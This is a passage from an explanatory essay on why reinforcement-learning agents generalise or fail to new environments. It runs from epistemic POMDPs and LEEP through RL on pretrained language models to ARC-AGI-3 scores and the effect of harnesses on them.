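Always giving the most likely answer is a very poor policy, because in 36% of cases the agent repeats the same mistake 20 times. The best policy is to remember which answers have failed. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy for an agent without memory is to guess each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here the square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent should guess the more likely label 57% of the time and the other 43%.

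In one experiment, DQN learned to repeat a single label for each picture, even after getting it wrong. On new pictures, it did worse than a version that guessed at random after its first mistake, and worse than one that tried the labels from most to least likely. All three scored the same in training, so training did not reward trying a different label after a mistake.

Ghosh and colleagues express this in terms of all the environments that fit what the agent has seen. In the clothing game, each of these is a different way of labelling the new pictures. The expected score of a policy π on new levels is

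Σ P(M | training levels) × R(π, M)

where M is one possible environment, P is the probability that M is the true one, and R is the average return of π in M. The formula holds if the probabilities start from the right assumptions about which environments are likely. An agent that maximises this sum behaves as if part of the situation were hidden from it, even when it can see the whole screen, because it cannot see which M it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, short for partially observed Markov decision process.

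The policy that works best in new levels may do worse than another policy in every training level. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, which works perfectly in every zoo it trained in, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. If the robot reads only 90% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows in a new zoo, but training will have taught it to use the map.

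*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a shorter article on the same work, applies the idea to mazes. An agent that walks into a wall sees the same image as before. If it has no memory and always takes its top-ranked action, it keeps walking into the wall until the episode ends. If it took a different action one time in ten, it would have a 65% chance of trying something else within ten moves.

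In Keshari's tests on new levels of the Procgen game Miner, agents that chose actions at random according to their learned probabilities scored 5.93 on average. The same networks averaged 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is below the 1.17 of random play. He considers repeated mistakes a plausible cause but did not isolate it. But in another game, Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action gave higher scores.

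An agent should act decisively where it is sure and explore where it is not, so adding the same amount of randomness everywhere isn't a full solution. Ghosh and colleagues therefore built LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels. LEEP combines them by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescaling. This makes the agent explore where the policies disagree. For example, if three policies give "left" 90% and "right" 10%, and the fourth does the reverse, the combined policy chooses each half the time, whereas simple averaging would choose "left" 70% of the time. During training, a penalty discourages each policy from straying too far from the combined one.

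With 200 training levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about as well on BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies trained without the penalty improved on PPO by less than LEEP did, so LEEP's gain did not come only from using several networks.

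This argument explains why an agent can fail on new levels without having learned a shortcut or a lookup table. It matters most when there are few training levels. In RandomMazes, the generalisation gap had disappeared by 128,000 levels, which suggests that enough levels can remove most of the harmful uncertainty within one generator. In a changed environment the agent is uncertain again, and being able to adapt helps. DeepMind's AdA (2023) trained in a version of XLand that also varied the rules for what happens when objects meet. It had a memory and several attempts at each unfamiliar task, and it often did better on later attempts than on its first.

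### Whether variety rewards general ability

Even a very varied set of environments might never reward general ability. Training on chess, Go and StarCraft produced programs that could do little else, although these games once seemed to require broad intelligence. Each new collection of games could have the same result on a larger scale, by rewarding skills that work across the collection but not outside it.

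Training produces general ability only if a general policy earns noticeably more reward than the best narrow ones and gradient descent can reach it by small improvements. The first condition can hold without the second, as it did for the networks that relied on a simple feature and ignored complex features that were slightly more accurate.

Human evolution shows that general intelligence can arise in an environment nobody designed, but it is weak evidence of how easily this happens. Only creatures that evolved general intelligence can ask the question, so they will always find that their own environment produced it, however rare such environments are.

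A sceptic can reply that a shortage of environments is not what holds agents back. Go was not difficult because researchers lacked a program that implemented the rules, and they can generate as many Procgen levels as they like. The CoinRun results partly support this view. With unlimited training levels, NatureCNN completed 90% of new levels and IMPALA 98%, so the difference came from the network. A shortage of environments also doesn't explain why some agents scored lower when they trained in 160 environments instead of 60.

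That reply is convincing about performance on existing games, but how far an agent generalises beyond them is a separate question. When trained on only 100 levels, NatureCNN and IMPALA did equally badly on new ones, so the number of training levels limited generalisation in that case. A coin that stays in the same place in every training level limits the agent in a similar way.

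## Agents built on pretrained language models

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights, so all they learned about coins, walls and enemies came from their training levels. An agent built on a language model is trained on a huge collection of text, and often images, before reinforcement learning begins. This pretraining may change which solution is easiest to fit.

### Why the starting point matters

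A policy-gradient method can strengthen only behaviour that the agent already tries. Suppose an agent picks one strategy per episode, and training adjusts a separate score for each strategy. The average update to strategy i's score is proportional to

p_i × (R_i − R̄)

where p_i is the chance of picking the strategy, R_i is its average return, and R̄ is the agent's average return overall. Suppose also that a general rule and a shortcut both earn 1, and everything else earns 0.

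| Starting point | Chance of trying the general rule | Chance of trying the shortcut | Stronger update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.01% | 10% | Shortcut, by a factor of 1,000 |
| Pretrained | 20% | 1% | General rule, by a factor of 20 |

The figures are invented, but they show how two agents could learn different rules from the same levels and rewards. For a pretrained agent, the general rule may be the easiest to fit because pretraining has already supplied most of it. Bad habits and memorised answers that pretraining has made likely are also easier to fit, for the same reason.

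### Changed rules and changed pictures

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked answers. It applied both to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which takes text and images as input.

In the card game, the model must combine the values of four playing cards, using each once, to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, but in the rule test they count as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "northeast" and is tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". Two more tests change the visuals, from black suits to red in the card game and from routes in New York to routes in cities around the world in the navigation task.

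The table gives success rates, except in the navigation rule tests, where it gives the percentage of correct steps. Both methods started from the same model and used the same amount of computation.

| Test | Before either method | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
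| New directions, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| New directions, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| New card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Before this training, the model already chose 80.8% of steps correctly under the new directions when given text descriptions. Reinforcement learning therefore added 11 points to an ability the model mostly had, while supervised fine-tuning almost eliminated it. The gains in the card game were much smaller, and even after reinforcement learning the model failed at about 85% of hands under the new rule.

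These tests are also easier than the CoinRun test in which the coin was moved, because the prompt includes the new rule. The model has to follow an instruction, whereas the CoinRun agents had no way to learn that anything had changed.

Without some supervised training first, every reinforcement learning run on the text version of the card game failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling responses from which the researchers could not extract an answer to reward. After too much supervised training, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule. Chu and colleagues note that other researchers have successfully trained a different base model without the supervised stage.

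The number of attempts also mattered in the card game, where a checking program responds to each answer and the model can try again. Training improved the score under the new rule by 5.99 points when the researchers allowed ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points when they allowed one. Part of the advantage may come from learning to revise a wrong answer, which Ghosh and colleagues' clothing agents failed to do. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap between the two methods largely to training data, and proposes filtering the supervised examples to narrow it.

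### Learning from one example

Justesen and colleagues' agents, trained on a single game level, often did worse than random play on other levels. Training a language model on a single problem can have a very different result. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one mathematics problem, rewarding it only for a correct final answer. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

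Another problem that worked about as well is to find the speed of wind pressing on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the answer key lists 12.8. Before training, the model usually got as far as this step, and 57.8% of its attempts ended in 12.7 or 12.70. It therefore had little to learn about solving the problem.

The model soon solved its training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand further training steps. Eventually its written solutions to the training problem became a mixture of correct reasoning and multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate. Removing weight decay made almost no difference, so this late improvement probably has a different cause from the grokking that Varma and colleagues studied.

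Much of the gain did not depend on a correct answer. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages varied output, the score still reached 63.4%. When they rewarded a wrong answer, 4, it reached 57.0%. They acknowledge that some examples may help mainly by correcting the format of the model's output. On one test problem, for instance, the untrained model repeated a fragment of text and never gave a final answer.

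The effect also depends on the starting model. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score only from 40.8% to 45.8%, though training on all 1,209 problems raised it less, to 43.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve scores in physics, chemistry and biology. This makes it even less likely that the example supplies the knowledge being tested.

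### Test questions seen in pretraining

A pretrained model may already have been trained on the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of questions, Qwen reproduced none.

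This may explain why rewarding Qwen at random also raised its MATH-500 score, a finding that Wu and colleagues confirmed. They attribute the rise to clipping, a part of the training method that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). With random rewards, clipping tends to push a probability back when it moves more than 20% from its old value. For a token with probability 0.50, the limits are 0.40 and 0.60, so the upward and downward pushes roughly balance. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. Random rewards therefore strengthen answers that the model already favours, which raises its score if it has memorised the correct ones.

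To test the explanation, the researchers generated arithmetic problems that could not have appeared in pretraining. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues did not repeat the single-example experiment, but that experiment's main result uses the same contaminated test and a model from the same family. The 73.6% figure is therefore poor evidence of new reasoning ability. Contamination is unlikely to explain all the gains, though. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the questions in Minerva Math, another test, yet Wang and colleagues raised its score there from 11.0% to 35.3% by training on 16 examples. Format correction could account for some of that gain. The model could complete none of the 30 AIME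 2025 questions from their first 60%, and training on one example raised its score on that test only from 6.7% to 10.8%.

### From one environment to another

Mathematics tests involve little interaction, so they are weaker evidence about agents than experiments that train a model in one environment and test it in others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments across five text-based environments. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percentage points.

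| Training environment | Gain there | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and about 3 in other environments. A smaller version gained 51 points and 3 points, respectively. Transfer between tasks in the same environment was much better. After the larger model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

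The averages combine large gains and large losses. Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, while training in BabyAI lowered it to 10.3%. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step. An agent could learn to rely on that list as a shortcut, but the experiment does not isolate this as the cause of the drop. Xi and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of environments gave a better overall balance.

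*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable pattern. In its preliminary experiments, agents' scores in unseen environments fell as their scores in the training environment rose. Training environments transferred better if they gave the agent more information to sort through and required longer plans. Realism mattered less. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, transferred better to a simulated science laboratory than training on household tasks did, although the household tasks look more like laboratory work. Adding irrelevant details to the agent's observations during training also helped, much as varied backgrounds help agents that learn from images.

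Some agents cope with entirely new environments. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a game-playing agent built on Google's Gemini model. The agent was tested in two environments absent from its agent training, the Viking survival game ASKA and the Minecraft test suite MineDojo. It outperformed its predecessor, SIMA 1, which struggled in both. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 task categories. However, Minecraft is a poor test of how such a model handles unfamiliar environments, because people have written about the game at length online. The comparison with SIMA 1 also does not separate the effect of Gemini's knowledge from other differences between the agents.

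If pretraining supplies most of the general solution, reinforcement learning should be less effective on tasks where pretraining helps little. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) provides some evidence of this from agents trained on Sokoban, Sudoku and FrozenLake (a game about crossing a slippery grid) in forms not covered by the model's pretraining. Training only slightly raised the success rate on a single attempt, and it lowered the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed.

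Training can raise an agent's success rate on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each puzzle on any attempt, it succeeds on 20% of single attempts and solves about 89% of the puzzles within ten attempts. If training makes it always solve the same quarter of the puzzles and never the rest, both figures become 25%. The agent now solves that quarter more reliably, but it has stopped trying the alternatives that sometimes solved the others.

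### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

Chollet based a test, now called ARC-AGI, on his 2019 argument. In the first two versions, the solver works out a pattern from a few examples and applies it to a new case. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 environments and gives the score for each level as

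score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Only actions in the game count, so time spent reasoning does not affect the score. At launch, the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, described it as the median among players who completed the level.

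When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, as rescored in April. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports later scores of 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model.

Astra could have scored 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing most levels efficiently and failing the rest. The second is more likely, because ARC Prize observes that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they work out a game's rules.

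### Why 99.9% is a different result

Astra also scored 99.9%, but with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the game). The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
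|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that widely repeated comparisons set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. These comparisons mix the improvement in the model with the benefit of a better memory. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

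Sol also scored higher with a better memory, reaching 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which Sol completed all six levels with these settings, although no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. Low scores on the Standard harness therefore partly reflect how well a model performs without its earlier reasoning. An EconoTimes report on Astra (2026), from late October, gives the same two figures.

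### Chollet's position in 2026

Chollet still objects to skill that comes from a designer's knowledge of the task. At the March launch, he argued on X that a truly general system should not need task-specific human guidance, since ordinary people manage without it. In a test with Duke University that illustrates his concern, Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

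In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, but accepts general settings that are available to all users and "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3". By that standard, retained reasoning and compaction are legitimate if the settings and costs are reported clearly.

Chollet co-founded ARC Prize and reviewed its article on Astra before publication. The article credits Astra with meeting the standard set by ARC-AGI-3, which was to build a working model of an unfamiliar environment efficiently and achieve goals there without instructions. It calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have closed-ended rules and goals. The article does not return to the comparison with a locality-sensitive hash table, but it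 keeps Chollet's 2019 demand that a test measure how efficiently a system acquires a skill, not just how much skill it has.

### Adaptation, coverage or search

Astra's results are hard to explain unless it adapted somewhat during play. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its notes recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact code it devised for each game. An agent that only repeated actions from similar-looking screens would have no use for such notes, and would fail whenever a familiar-looking object followed a new rule.

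Search alone does not explain the results either. The Brute, which searched Atari games by trying actions, would use far too many moves to score well here. A model can instead search in its reasoning without using up moves, but this helps it plan only once it knows the game's rules, including what each action does. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote maze solvers and planners, then checked their predictions against the game.

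On the Standard harness, Astra generally scored higher with more reasoning effort, as expected if search mattered. With the Provider Adapter, which let it keep its earlier work, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. It therefore did not need to deliberate at length before each move when using the adapter, although it could still have done some planning in the text it wrote.

It is harder to rule out that training data covered similar puzzles more densely, because ARC-AGI-3 counts a model's experience within a game but not its practice beforehand. Opus 5 and Astra both appeared after the format became public, so their developers could have trained them on such puzzles. The Decoder's report on Opus 5 raises this possibility for Anthropic but notes that it is not evidence of training on the actual test games.

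The same report describes Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, which suggests that it recognised the type of game. In a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on data from this genre of game, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

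These results are for Opus 5 and may not apply to Astra, but they show how a model could adapt within a new game even if much of that ability came from practice on similar ones. Such a model would have learned a general method for this kind of puzzle, which is far more than a table of screens and actions. To test how much further the method generalises, researchers would need games whose rules combine in ways the training data did not cover.
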